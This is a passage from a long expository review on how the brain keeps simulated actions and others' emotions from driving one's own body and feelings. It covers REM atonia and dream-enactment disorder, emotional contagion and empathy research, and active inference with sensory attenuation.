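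This is good evidence that the medulla cells are necessary for normal atonia in rats, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the spinal cord. Other researchers found that mice kept their atonia when the same part of the medulla could no longer release these chemicals. When they blocked inhibition in the upper spinal cord, the mice's upper bodies jerked.

REM atonia spares the eye muscles and the diaphragm, so the sleeper can still breathe. Small twitches of the hands and feet also still occur, mostly during bursts of rapid eye movement. *REM sleep behavior disorder* (Sobreira-Neto, Stelzer and colleagues, 2023) links these twitches to the red nucleus, a midbrain structure that sends signals to the spinal cord. Inhibition makes a motor neuron harder to fire, but a strong enough burst of excitation can still fire it.

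### Cats that moved in their dreams

In 1965, Michel Jouvet and François Delorme destroyed a small area on both sides of the pons in 35 cats. The cats permanently lost their atonia, the muscle paralysis of REM sleep. Damage to other parts of the brainstem did not have this effect. Two or three weeks later, the cats began to behave during REM sleep as if they were acting out dreams.

Schenck and Mahowald summarise later observations of six such cats, which Jouvet's group left undisturbed. The cats followed invisible objects with their heads and eyes, stalked, attacked, backed away in fear, and sometimes leapt so hard that they hit the ceiling of the cage. Attacks were the most common behaviour, even in cats that were friendly when awake. But the cats never ate or mated in their sleep, and they never yowled when they fought.

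Adrian Morrison's group found that the behaviour depended on the location and extent of the damage. Some cats only twitched and jerked, others looked around and searched, others stalked and attacked, and some walked. If the damage had only removed atonia, all the cats should have behaved the same way, so Schenck and Mahowald conclude that it must also release the brainstem regions that generate movements such as walking. In one of Morrison's experiments, 13 of 15 cats also explored more when awake, which suggests that the damage had weakened a restraint that operates outside sleep too.

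Research on people supports the same conclusion. Alpin, Jovanoski and colleagues (2026), in *Pathophysiology of REM sleep behaviour disorder*, note that some people lose atonia but seldom or never act out dreams. They attribute the loss of atonia mainly to the pathway through the pons and medulla, and think complex movements probably also require a release of the circuits for locomotion and emotion. Researchers once thought these two faults were independent, but Alpin and colleagues think it more likely that they overlap. The sedative clonazepam can also reduce bursts of movement without fully restoring atonia, according to Guerra-Crespo, Ortega-Robles and Arias-Carrión (2026) in *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration*, though the evidence comes from small groups.

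### People who act out their dreams

In 1986, Schenck, Mahowald and their colleagues described five patients aged 60 to 72 who moved violently in REM sleep. One called his condition "physically moving dreams". The following year, the researchers named it REM sleep behaviour disorder. Before diagnosis, patients protected themselves by sleeping on the floor of an empty room or tying themselves to the bed. Some men dreamed they were defending their wives from an attacker and woke to find they were hitting their wives.

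People with the disorder punch, kick and shout with their eyes closed. They may also laugh, sing, or seem to smoke or give a speech. When they wake, they are usually not confused and often remember a dream that fits what they were doing. Unlike sleepwalkers, they rarely leave the bed. In studies that Sobreira-Neto and colleagues cite, the patient or a partner was injured in 48% to 77% of cases. But injury is the most common reason for seeing a doctor, so people with milder forms are probably missing from these figures.

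Most of the movements are much simpler than these stories suggest. Drakatos, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Differential motor signatures in isolated and narcolepsy-related REM sleep behaviour disorder*, analysed overnight videos of 34 patients who had the disorder but no other neurological illness. Of the 655 movement episodes, 80% were elementary and 20% complex. About 17% seemed to be part of a scene. Only 4% were violent, but 16 of the 34 patients were violent at least once.

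The disorder is often an early sign of brain disease. Stefani and colleagues report that in the largest international study, of 1,280 patients, 6.3% a year developed Parkinson's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies or multiple system atrophy, and 73% had done so within 12 years. In all three diseases, clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein build up in the brain. The leading explanation is that the clumps damage the atonia cells before reaching the dopamine-producing cells whose loss causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Mice injected with clumped alpha-synuclein in the sublaterodorsal nucleus first behaved as if they had the sleep disorder, then developed signs like those of Parkinson's as the clumps spread. The evidence in people is thinner. Researchers have examined the brains of only five patients who died before another neurological illness appeared. All five had changes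 typical of these diseases, but the studies had no comparison group of healthy brains.

### Does the movement follow the dream, or the dream the movement?

If atonia holds back simulated actions, the movements of people who lose it should match their dreams. *Dreaming in Parasomnias*, a review by Fasiello, Scarpelli and colleagues (2022), describes a series of 93 patients, 67 of whom had reported dreams. The researchers who studied them connected 62 of those reports (93%) to the patient's behaviour. The reports came from patients' histories, though, and someone who wakes up punching the headboard may easily remember a fight because of the punching.

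In *Can observers link dream content to behaviours in rapid eye movement sleep*, Valli, Frauscher and colleagues (2012) ran a stricter test of whether sleepers' movements match their dreams. They woke six patients with parkinsonism from REM sleep 35 times, and 17 awakenings produced both a filmed movement and a remembered dream. Seven judges watched each film and tried to pick the matching dream from four. They were correct 39.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the movements carried some information about the dreams. But accuracy for individual films ranged from 0% to 100%, and many of the movements were probably too simple to identify.

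Even a perfect match between dream and movement wouldn't show that the dream caused the movement. In *A new view of “dream enactment” in REM sleep behavior disorder*, Blumberg and Plumeau (2016) argue that many of the movements may start in the brainstem and that sensations from the moving limbs then shape the dream. A sleeper whose arm jerks might dream that she is fighting someone off. They point out that stimulating parts of the brainstem in rats and monkeys produces defensive and aggressive behaviour much like that of patients with the disorder, so complex movements don't require the motor cortex.

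Several other findings fit Blumberg and Plumeau's view that the movements shape the dreams. Most of the filmed movements were simple, and the cats showed only a limited set of behaviours, mainly exploring, attacking and defending. Clonazepam calms patients' dreams as well as their movements, as their view would predict, although the drug could also affect both directly. Some patients act as if they are dreaming but never remember a dream. *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) argues that these patients dream and forget, but on Blumberg and Plumeau's view they may not have been dreaming.

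Other evidence supports the idea that dreams can drive movement. Healthy people dream of running and fighting while their limbs hardly move, so a dream can contain a movement without sensations from a moving limb. Some people who know they are dreaming can signal this to experimenters by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. Their intention must come before the movement, and it reaches the eye muscles, which atonia spares. *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming* reports that 90% of patients' eye movements during goal-directed actions, such as climbing a ladder, fitted the action. But two earlier studies of healthy sleepers found that their eye movements matched their dreamed gaze no better than chance.

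In *Modulating dream experience*, a weak electrical current over the areas of the cortex that control movement and touch reduced movement in people's dreams. This suggests that the motor cortex helps produce dreamed movements, but it doesn't show that the cortex drives the limbs when atonia fails.

Influence probably runs in both directions. The jerks likely start in the brainstem, while giving a speech or climbing a ladder looks more like a dream being acted out. If nearly all the movements began in the brainstem, atonia would still block movement, but it would provide little evidence that simulated actions tend to be carried out unless something prevents them.

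### Why the waking brain can't use the same block

REM atonia can be indiscriminate because a sleeper doesn't need to move. It stops a dreamed punch and a stray jerk in the same way, regardless of who is acting in the dream. The brain turns it on during REM sleep and off on waking.

Gordon argues that a waking person often has to act while simulating someone else's action. Blocking all her motor neurons would stop her own movements too, so her brain needs a selective gate, unless a threshold or output-null patterns already keep the simulated action from moving her.

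People with narcolepsy sometimes have attacks of cataplexy, often set off by laughter, in which they lose muscle tone while fully conscious. *REM Sleep at its Core* attributes these attacks to the circuit that suppresses muscle tone during REM sleep, which switches on at the wrong time. During an attack, people can't carry out their own intentions, however clearly they distinguish them from other people's.

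So atonia has dedicated machinery, but that machinery serves a state of sleep and doesn't support the idea of a special process for telling self from other. Atonia also differs from the general control used in the finger task, since a sleeper doesn't have to choose between responses. It is a bigger problem for the separation account. If the brain coded dreamed movements so that they couldn't drive the muscles, losing atonia should release very few of them. The cats and patients suggest otherwise, at least for movements that come from the dream. But a dreamer is usually simulating her own actions, and the brain may code those differently from actions she sees someone else perform.

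Patients' dreams could help to test this, because dreams contain other characters. Fasiello and colleagues report that in the series of 93 patients, most of the dreams patients described involved defending themselves against people or animals, and only 2% involved attacking someone. This might mean patients act out only their own part. But an attacker's punch looks much like a defender's, and the judges in Valli's experiment weren't asked whose movements they were seeing. Researchers would need to look for sounds or gestures that only another character could have made, such as barking during a dream about a dog. If patients made them, their brains would be producing commands for other characters' actions as well as their own, and the block would be holding back both kinds.

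## What keeps another person's emotion from becoming one's own?

The brain can stop a movement by stopping the muscles, but feelings don't depend on the muscles in that way. During a nightmare, for example, atonia stops the sleeper's legs from moving, but she still feels afraid. So if watching a friend cry starts some of the processes of sadness in a woman, keeping her body still may not stop her from becoming sad.

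Psychologists distinguish three things that can happen when a woman sees that a man is sad. In facial mimicry, her face makes the same expression as his, whether or not she feels anything. In emotional contagion, his sadness makes her sad, but she experiences the sadness as her own and may blame it on a bad night's sleep. In empathy, she feels some of his sadness but knows that it comes from him. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* describes a model by Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding in which contagion comes first and becomes empathy when the person attributes the feeling to someone else. Newborn babies cry when they hear other babies cry, presumably without working out whose distress it is.

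A gate for emotion could therefore stop the feeling from spreading at all, or let it through but keep track of whose it is.

### From face to feeling

Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson proposed the best-known theory of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* describes the theory as having two stages. People automatically copy the expressions, voices and postures of those around them, and feedback from their own faces and bodies then produces the matching emotion. If this is right, a mechanism that blocked the copied movements would also block the emotion. For example, a woman whose face didn't copy her friend's would not catch his sadness, at least by this route.

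The evidence for the first step is good. Ulf Dimberg showed people still photographs of happy or angry faces and recorded the electrical activity of their facial muscles. Happy faces activated the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth, and angry faces activated the one that draws the eyebrows together. According to *An investigation of the modulatory effects of empathic and autistic traits*, such responses usually appear within a second. *Smile Mimicry and Emotional Contagion in Audio-Visual Computer-Mediated Communication* describes them as hard to suppress. So although the woman's arm stays still when her friend reaches for his coffee, her face probably moves slightly when he smiles. But she may be reacting to how his face makes her feel rather than copying it, since a smile is pleasant to look at and an angry face isn't.

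Researchers have long argued about whether moving the face changes how a person feels. In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and his colleagues had people hold a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, or between their lips, which prevents smiling. Those with the pen between their teeth found cartoons funnier. *Kinds of Replication* reports that when 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people, the average difference in ratings was only 0.03 points on a ten-point scale.

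*A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) compared holding a pen in the mouth with two more direct ways of posing a smile, in 3,878 people from 19 countries. Some participants copied a smile from a photograph, and others moved particular facial muscles as instructed. Both of these methods made people happier, whether or not they already had something to be happy about, but the evidence for the pen was less conclusive. One possible reason, according to *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (Medical Xpress, 2022), is that holding a pen may make people clench their teeth, which they don't usually do in a real smile. Another is that people who pose a smile know they are smiling, which could influence how happy they say they are. Knowing what face they were making could also have influenced the roughly 120 adults in *SMILE, YOU'LL FEEL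 BETTER* (Kravljaca and Stanley, 2024), who reported more anger and less happiness while posing an angry face.

So a deliberate expression probably does affect how people feel, at least a little. But the copying that Dimberg recorded is much weaker and briefer than a posed smile, and it isn't deliberate. Holding a pen in the mouth is closer to this copying in one respect, because it moves the face without the person intending an expression, but the evidence that it affects feelings is the weakest.

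If people catch emotions through mimicry, those who copy a face more should also feel more of the emotion it shows. *The shared neural substrates of emotional mimicry and emotional contagion* describes two studies that tested this with photographs or videos. In both, people's facial responses were unrelated to the emotions they reported. Noisy measurements could hide a weak link, but these results don't support the idea that mimicry is the main way emotion spreads.

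Emotion can also spread without copying. If a flight attendant looks frightened, passengers may become frightened too, because they infer from her expression that the plane may be in danger. *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation* calls this social appraisal. The passengers' fear is their own because it is about their own danger, and a mechanism that blocked it would harm them.

### Copying what a face means

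Ursula Hess and Agneta Fischer argue that people copy the emotion they understand a face to express, rather than automatically copying its movements, and that they do so mainly when they want to be on good terms with the other person. Copying a smile commits a person to little, but responding to someone's sadness with sadness may suggest an offer of help, so people should be more selective about copying sadness. On this theory, someone who doesn't copy a stranger's expression may never have started to copy it, so there may be nothing to suppress.

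Some evidence suggests that people copy others selectively. *The Modulation of Mimicry by Ethnic Group-Membership and Emotional Expressions* (Rauchbauer, Majdandžić and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 study by Patrick Bourgeois and Hess in which people copied smiles equally from members of their own group and of another group. In the 2016 paper's own experiments, White students did the finger task while a face appeared above the hand. Automatic imitation was stronger when the face was an angry Black woman's than when it was an angry White woman's. The researchers suggest that people also copy others to appease them, and report that the effect grew when the people shown were described as physically threatening.

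This result supports Hess and Fischer's view that social meaning affects copying, but a theory in which people copy both those they like and those they fear is hard to prove wrong. In the first experiment, the same woman posed for both photographs of each group, so the students may have been reacting to something else about those two women. Copying a finger movement is also very different from sharing an emotion.

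### Sharing someone's pain

In 2004, Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women while either the woman or her partner received a painful electric shock to the hand. A coloured signal showed her who would get the shock. She could see her partner's hand but not his face, so she had no expression to copy. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which both contribute to how unpleasant pain is, became more active whether the shock went to her or to her partner. Regions that register where a pain is and what it feels like responded only to her own shocks.

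The women seem to have shared the unpleasantness of their partners' pain without the physical sensation. The missing sensation might help a person tell whose pain it is.

Later researchers questioned whether the shared activity had much to do with pain. In 2011, André Mouraux, Giandomenico Iannetti and their colleagues found that painless touches, sounds and flashes could activate largely the same regions, perhaps because those regions respond to anything that stands out. In 2016, Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and their colleagues compared detailed patterns of activity. They found one pattern that predicted how much heat hurt people and another that predicted how they responded to pictures of injuries, but neither predicted the other response.

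Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues found evidence on the other side in 2015, when a fake painkiller reduced both people's own pain and their response to someone else's. A drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids cancelled both effects, which suggests that feeling pain and responding to another person's pain share some chemistry. The group later found that the fake painkiller also dulled people's responses to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else felt it, but the opioid blocker didn't cancel that effect. People therefore seem to share a general unpleasantness, and may also share something specific to pain.

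Krishnan's evidence that the brain codes another person's pain differently from one's own is the most useful finding on restraint. Monkeys' premotor cortex similarly shows separate patterns for performing an action and watching one. If the two kinds of pain are coded differently, the brain may need to do little to keep another person's pain from hurting.

### When two people feel different things

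Most people who watch someone in pain are comfortable themselves, so they have no strong feeling of their own to confuse with the other person's. In 2013, Giorgia Silani, Tania Singer, Claus Lamm and their colleagues created a conflict between the two people's feelings. Two women sat back to back, each with her left hand hidden under a curtain. A screen showed two pictures, labelled "You" and "Other". While the participant saw, for example, a slug under "You", an experimenter stroked her hand with something that felt like one. The picture under "Other" indicated what was touching the other woman, perhaps a soft pom-pom. The participant rated the pleasantness of her own touch in some parts of the experiment and of the other woman's in others, from −10 to +10.

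The researchers compared trials in which both touches were pleasant or both unpleasant with trials in which they differed. If a woman rates the other's pom-pom as less pleasant when she has a slug on her own hand than when she has a rose, her disgust has affected her judgement. Her ratings of her own touch might also shift because conflicting pictures are distracting, so the researchers subtracted that shift and called the remainder the emotional egocentricity bias.

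| Experiment | Women | Shift when judging the other's feeling | Shift when judging her own | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch for 3 seconds | 72 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Touch for 1 second | 24 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.80 |
| Touch for 3 seconds, after magnetic pulses over the top of the head | 23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Touch for 3 seconds, after magnetic pulses over the right supramarginal gyrus | 22 | 1.49 | 0.29 | 1.20 |

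In the first experiment, the bias was less than half a point. It was larger when the touch lasted only one second, perhaps because people need time to set their own feeling aside. The right supramarginal gyrus is a region of the parietal lobe just in front of the part of the TPJ that people use to reason about minds. In brain scans, it was more active when the women judged a feeling that conflicted with their own, though their ratings in the scanner didn't show a clear bias. Dampening the region with fifteen minutes of slow magnetic pulses made the bias much larger, which suggests that the region helps people overcome it.

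The comparison is less impressive because the control group was unusually unbiased. The researchers also compared the women whose supramarginal gyrus they had disrupted with those in the first experiment. The women who received the pulses still showed a larger bias, but the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.034, one-sided).

Some of the same researchers tried to confirm the finding but did not succeed. In *When differences matter*, Bukowski, Tik and colleagues gave 31 women rapid bursts of pulses over the supramarginal gyrus in one session and, as a control, over the top of the head in another, a week apart. Each woman did twice as many trials as in the earlier study. The pulses should have increased the bias, but it tended to shrink (p = 0.069). An unplanned analysis then found that the bias had decreased in women who rated themselves as less good at understanding others and increased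 in those who rated themselves highly. This result needs a fresh test. *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?*, an experiment with electrical current, found the bias in 47 adults but no conclusive evidence that the region plays a general part in controlling it.

The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for the claim about the brain. The bias has appeared when people felt happy or hurt after others included or excluded them in a ball game (*Emotional Ego- and Altercentric Biases in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder*), and when two people in the same room could see each other being touched (*Mothers are more egocentric towards their own child's bodily feelings*). But it need not come from a failure to tell self from other, because a person may use her own feelings as a clue to someone else's. *Affective states influence emotion perception* reports that people's moods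 affect how they read strangers' faces, and argues that this effect shouldn't count as a measure of the ability to tell self from other.

A larger problem is that the bias doesn't directly show why other people's emotions don't take over. It measures how a woman's own feeling affects her view of someone else's, which is the reverse of contagion. Contagion would appear in her ratings of the touch she received herself, which Silani's team treated as a control. The other woman's experience made a difference of 0.17 points to those ratings, which could easily have been chance, and disrupting the supramarginal gyrus didn't clearly increase it. Bukowski's team measured influence in both directions and found effects of only about 0.05 and 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

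Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm (2024), in *Comparing self–other distinction across motor, cognitive and affective domains*, found a larger influence using sounds. A participant might hear a woman being attacked while a picture of an applauding crowd showed what another person was supposedly hearing. When the two conflicted, people's ratings of their own feelings became 0.76 points less extreme on a scale from −10 to +10. But a picture of a cheering crowd is pleasant in itself, so the picture alone may have caused this change, rather than the other person's supposed feelings.

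### When someone else's suffering is too much

Psychologists call it personal distress when another person's suffering makes someone anxious or upset on her own account. She may want to leave the room, while someone who feels concern wants to help. Pronizius and colleagues explain that if people couldn't tell self from other, they would resonate too strongly with others' emotions, and so feel more distress and less concern. According to *Facial Reactivity to Emotional Stimuli is Related to Empathic Concern*, people who catch emotions easily may become distressed if they don't notice the contagion or can't control it.

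An experiment by Daniel Batson and his colleagues in 1997 supports part of this explanation. Students listened to an interview with a young woman in serious trouble. Those who imagined how she felt mostly reported concern for her, while those who imagined how they would feel in her place reported both concern and more distress. Imagining oneself in another person's place therefore seems to make their suffering harder to bear.

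But the students knew whose trouble it was, as does someone who leaves the room because she can't stand to see her friend cry. Personal distress may begin with her mistaking his feeling for her own, but it can also be an ordinary emotional reaction to what is happening to him. In that case, she needs to get better at calming down rather than at telling self from other, and calming down may depend on general control. In line with this, Bukowski and colleagues cite a finding that people who better controlled their aversion to seeing a needle enter an anaesthetised hand had more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

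### The same restraint as for movement?

If Sowden and Shah are right that their single process also controls empathy, people who are good at resisting imitation should also be good at keeping other people's emotions apart from their own. Pronizius and colleagues tested this in 243 people, who did the finger task, a perspective-taking task, the emotion task with sounds, and two tests of general control. Scores for keeping another person's emotion out of one's own ratings had correlations of −0.08 with scores for resisting imitation, −0.01 with perspective-taking scores, and 0.03 with Stroop scores. None of these correlations was distinguishable from zero.

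These results are a problem for the broadest form of the self-other account, and they don't support the general-control account either. But scores on the finger task are unstable, and scores on the emotion task may be too. The emotion task also measures ratings, while the other tasks measure speed, and the researchers had to drop a quarter of its trials because people didn't mind the bees that were meant to be unpleasant.

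The brain evidence also suggests that resisting imitation and keeping another person's emotion separate from one's own are partly distinct processes. The area that Silani's team found didn't overlap with those that earlier studies had linked to resisting imitation, although magnetic pulses aimed at one could have reached the other. Stimulating the right TPJ helped people resist imitation in some experiments, but in *Modulating vicarious tactile perception with transcranial electrical current stimulation* it didn't change how seeing someone else's touch affected their own sense of touch. In De Guzman's experiment, practice at resisting imitation changed responses to another person's pain, which is weak evidence that the two processes are linked.

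The same process seems unlikely to both hold back simulated actions and keep another person's emotion from becoming one's own, though the evidence is too weak to exclude it. An arm either reaches or stays still, but a feeling can spread a little, and people often want it to. Several things probably limit how far a feeling spreads. People seem to represent another's pain in a less sensory form than their own, they may copy expressions selectively, and they can calm themselves when a feeling becomes too strong.

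None of these requires the brain to work out whose feeling it is. Empathy does, by definition, so a process that tells self from other has a clearer role in empathy than in resisting imitation. But that process identifies the source of a feeling, and a woman who knows she is sad because her friend is sad may be just as sad as if she didn't know.

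## If action is a prediction that makes itself true, why do predictions about others not move us?

Active inference is a theory of the brain, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, in which people move by predicting that they will move. This would give ideomotor theory a mechanism, but it also makes it harder to explain why people so rarely copy each other. People constantly predict what others are about to do, and if predictions cause movement, these predictions should make them move too.

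According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and works to keep the prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual input, small. It can do this by revising the prediction. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026), in *Active inference and speech motor control*, give the example of someone in a park who expects the shape coming towards her to be a dog, sees the features of a fox, and changes her mind. The brain can also reduce the error by acting. Someone who predicts the feeling of a cup in her hand can make the prediction come true by picking up the cup.

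### Predictions instead of commands

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) argues that the motor cortex predicts how a limb will feel, and that reflexes in the spinal cord then make the prediction come true. The prediction is about proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement that comes from sensors in the muscles and joints. On the usual view, the brain instead works out what each muscle has to do and sends it a command.

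When a doctor taps below someone's knee, the tap stretches a thigh muscle. Sensors in the muscle detect the stretch and signal motor neurons, which make the muscle contract and undo the stretch. Adams and colleagues propose that the brain can set off the same kind of reflex without a tap. Suppose a woman's brain predicts the sensations of an arm stretched out to a cup, while signals from her muscles indicate that the arm is resting on the table. Motor neurons respond to the mismatch by contracting her muscles until the signals match the prediction, so her brain doesn't have to calculate how hard each muscle should pull.

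The main evidence Adams and colleagues give is anatomical: the fibres running down from the motor cortex, they argue, resemble those that carry predictions from higher to lower areas of the visual system. They also cite experiments by Michael Graziano in which half a second of electrical stimulation in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular place, wherever the arm had started. That suggests the cortex specifies a destination rather than muscle forces, but critics object that such long stimulation is unlike the brain's normal activity. An older theory, in which the brain set a target length for each muscle and left the rest to the stretch reflex, failed partly because the reflex proved too weak. In Adams and colleagues' version, signals from the brain both act on the motor neurons and adjust the sensitivity of the muscle sensors.

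### The same prediction while watching

According to active inference, when the woman sees her friend reach for his coffee, her brain makes sense of his movement with the same model it uses to produce her own. That model predicts both how a reaching arm looks and how it feels. If the predicted feeling got to her reflexes, her own arm would reach too. Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013), in *Reflections on agranular architecture*, ask why this doesn't happen.

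In 2011, Karl Friston, Jérémie Mattout and James Kilner proposed an answer based on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or an error. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a signal whose random errors have a standard deviation of half a unit has a precision of 4. On their account, while the woman watches, her brain gives errors about her own limbs little or no precision, so those errors don't trigger her reflexes. Errors about what she sees keep a high precision, so she can still follow what her friend is doing.

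*The phantastic organ* describes how Friston's group tested the idea on a simulated arm, whose model predicted that its finger would move towards a series of places in turn. When the agent acted, it fulfilled these predictions by moving its joints, and the finger traced something like handwriting. The researchers then gave it only the sight of the movement, as if it were watching someone else write. The same internal states became active, much as mirror neurons do, but the agent didn't move its arm. This shows that one model can serve for both acting and watching if something sets the precision correctly, which the researchers did themselves in the simulation.

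### One variable, worked through

The idea is easier to follow with a single variable, the position of the woman's hand. Let 0 be the table and 1 be the cup. Her brain predicts m = 1, and her muscles report s = 0. Her brain's estimate, μ, is the average of the two, weighted by their precisions:

μ = (πs × s + πm × m) ÷ (πs + πm)

The push on her reflexes is the gap between the estimate and the report, multiplied by the report's precision, or πs × (μ − s). This is the simplest form of the rule that *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) uses in a much fuller model. The last column shows what happens if the reflexes have a precision of their own.

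| What her brain relies on | πs | πm | Estimate μ | Push | Push if reflexes have their own precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the muscles' report | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 (precision 4) |
| Mostly the prediction | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 (precision 4) |
| Only the prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (precision 0) |

The last row shows the proposed state of someone watching the movement. Her estimate is 1, so she represents all of it, but nothing pushes her arm.

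The other rows show a complication. Friston and his colleagues hold that a person also has to rely less on her body's report to start moving. While her hand is still on the table, the report is evidence that she isn't reaching, and a brain that trusted it would revise the prediction rather than fulfil it. In the example, relying less on the report raises her estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, but the push doesn't change because the reflexes give less weight to a larger gap. Low precision is supposed to help her move when she acts and keep her still when she watches, and in this example a single precision can't do both.

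Two separate precisions can explain why a person's predictions move her when she acts but not when she watches someone else. When she acts, her brain could give little weight to signals from her muscles in its own estimate but keep her reflexes sensitive, which gives a push of 3.2. When she watches, it could make the reflexes insensitive. Shipp and colleagues argue something similar, that the motor cortex needs shielding from the errors that drive the reflexes.

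The reflexes' precision also has to be very close to zero. In this simple model, s rises as her hand moves, and even a tiny push carries the hand all the way to the cup. With πs = 0.1 and πm = 4, the push is about 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the hand would move slowly but still arrive, unless the muscles don't respond to pushes below some threshold. But if the precision were zero, she couldn't use that arm while watching her friend. People in the finger task lift their own finger within half a second of seeing another hand move, so their brains would have to turn the precision down only partly. That might explain why seeing the other hand move still slows them a little.

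### Why self-made touch feels weaker

People can hardly tickle themselves, which is the best-known evidence that the brain turns down the body's signals during movement. Researchers call this weakening of self-made sensations sensory attenuation. Sukhwinder Shergill and his colleagues measured it in 2003 with a force-matching task. A device presses on one of a person's fingers, and the person then presses on the same spot with a finger of the other hand until the force feels equally strong. People consistently press harder than the device did, but not when they use a joystick to control the device instead.

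The older explanation is that the brain predicts the touch from a copy of the motor command, and that the touch feels weak when it closely matches the prediction. Brown and colleagues object that people also feel an experimenter's touches less strongly while moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before, although the brain can't predict those touches from the motor command. They propose that the brain lowers the precision of touch and proprioception during movement because the movement couldn't happen otherwise.

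Brown and colleagues link lower precision to a weaker feeling by assuming that people report the lowest force they are confident of. Suppose a device's push and a person's own push are both 2 newtons, and her uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 0.1 newtons for the device's push and 0.5 for her own. The bottom of her 90% range is then about 1.8 newtons for the device and 1.2 for herself, so her own push feels weaker and she presses harder to match. These figures are invented, but Brown and colleagues' simulation closely reproduced the real results. The match depends on their assumption about how people judge intensity, which they had not tested.

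In a simulation by Brown and colleagues, movement shrank as they reduced sensory attenuation. It fell to about half its full size when the sensory signals and the prediction were equally precise. Making the prediction more precise restored the movement, but the simulated person then wrongly inferred that something was pushing back against her finger. Brown and colleagues compare this with the delusion, common in schizophrenia, that someone else controls one's actions. People with schizophrenia do match forces more accurately than others.

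Wiese (2017) argues in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that if active inference is right, the brain has to misrepresent the world to act in it, and that this misrepresentation is useful.

### Disputes about the cause

In the force-matching task, the finger that feels the push as weaker is on the hand that stays still. Lowering the precision of signals from the moving hand might help that hand move, but it is unclear why the still finger should also become less sensitive. Brown and colleagues' model has a single channel for touch, so it doesn't distinguish between the two hands.

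*Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (2022) describes results that make this more of a problem. The attenuation shrinks a great deal or disappears when people make the same kind of pressing movement with their hands some distance apart, and it disappears when someone else moves the person's hand. If the brain lowered precision simply because a movement requires it, the distance between the hands shouldn't matter. The researchers distinguish this effect from tactile gating, in which a moving limb becomes less sensitive to touch in general.

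Evidence that the brain turns down signals from the body may therefore concern gating rather than the force-matching effect. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which researchers stimulated a nerve in the arm and recorded the brain's response. The response shrank just before people moved, as active inference predicts. But it also shrank when someone else moved the arm, even though the person then had no prediction of her own to protect.

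*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) presents a newer model that explains force matching without assuming that movement requires lowered sensory precision. In this model, the brain weakens a touch according to a prediction based on the person's movement. The prediction is noisy, so the felt strength of self-made touches should also vary more from trial to trial. Prediction causes the gap between pressing directly and using a joystick, while some of the remaining error comes from memory, since people have to remember the force they are matching. The greater variability doesn't decide between the theories, because low precision for touch should also make people less consistent.

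Some researchers have argued that action makes predicted touch feel stronger rather than weaker. *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* (2023) tested this in 30 people. They felt a force of 2 newtons on the left index finger after tapping a sensor with the right, after moving the right finger without touching anything, or while keeping both hands still, and then compared it with another force. Moving did not make the touch feel stronger. Attenuation therefore seems to be a secure finding, though its cause still seems uncertain.

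### The watcher's own body

Force-matching experiments test people who are moving. There is much less evidence that the brain weakens signals from the body, or the reflexes that respond to them, when people watch someone else move, as the proposal about watching requires.

Hilt, Gueugneau and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*, vibrated people's hamstrings, which makes the muscles send false signals of movement. The vibration made nine people walk forwards about 9% faster and backwards about 8% slower, and it changed the speed at which they imagined walking by nearly the same amounts. Another nine people watched someone walk the first 3 metres of a 9-metre path. Goggles then blocked their view, and they indicated when they thought the walker would reach the end. Vibration shifted their estimates in the opposite direction from its effects on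 walking. If watchers gave the signals from their own muscles no precision, vibration shouldn't have affected their estimates, so any reduction in precision must be partial, at least in this task. The groups were small, and Hilt and colleagues designed the study to test a different predictive theory, in which the brain does use motor commands.

Reflexes should provide a more direct test. Researchers can make a muscle twitch by stimulating a nerve in the arm, which sends a signal to the spinal cord and back. *The role of attention in human motor resonance* (2017) explains that the size of this twitch changes while people watch an action, and that the change depends on signals from the motor cortex. The brain would need this kind of influence over reflexes to make them less sensitive, as Shipp and colleagues propose.

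But watching someone move doesn't simply weaken the observer's reflexes. In *Observing a Movement Correction during Walking Affects Evoked Responses* (2014), people walked while watching someone else occasionally step over an obstacle. The walkers' leg reflexes changed as if they were taking that step themselves, yet their walking didn't change. The researchers concluded that the spinal cord was preparing for a movement that might soon be necessary. These reflexes were responses to skin stimulation, though, whereas active inference relies mainly on reflexes that respond to muscle stretch.

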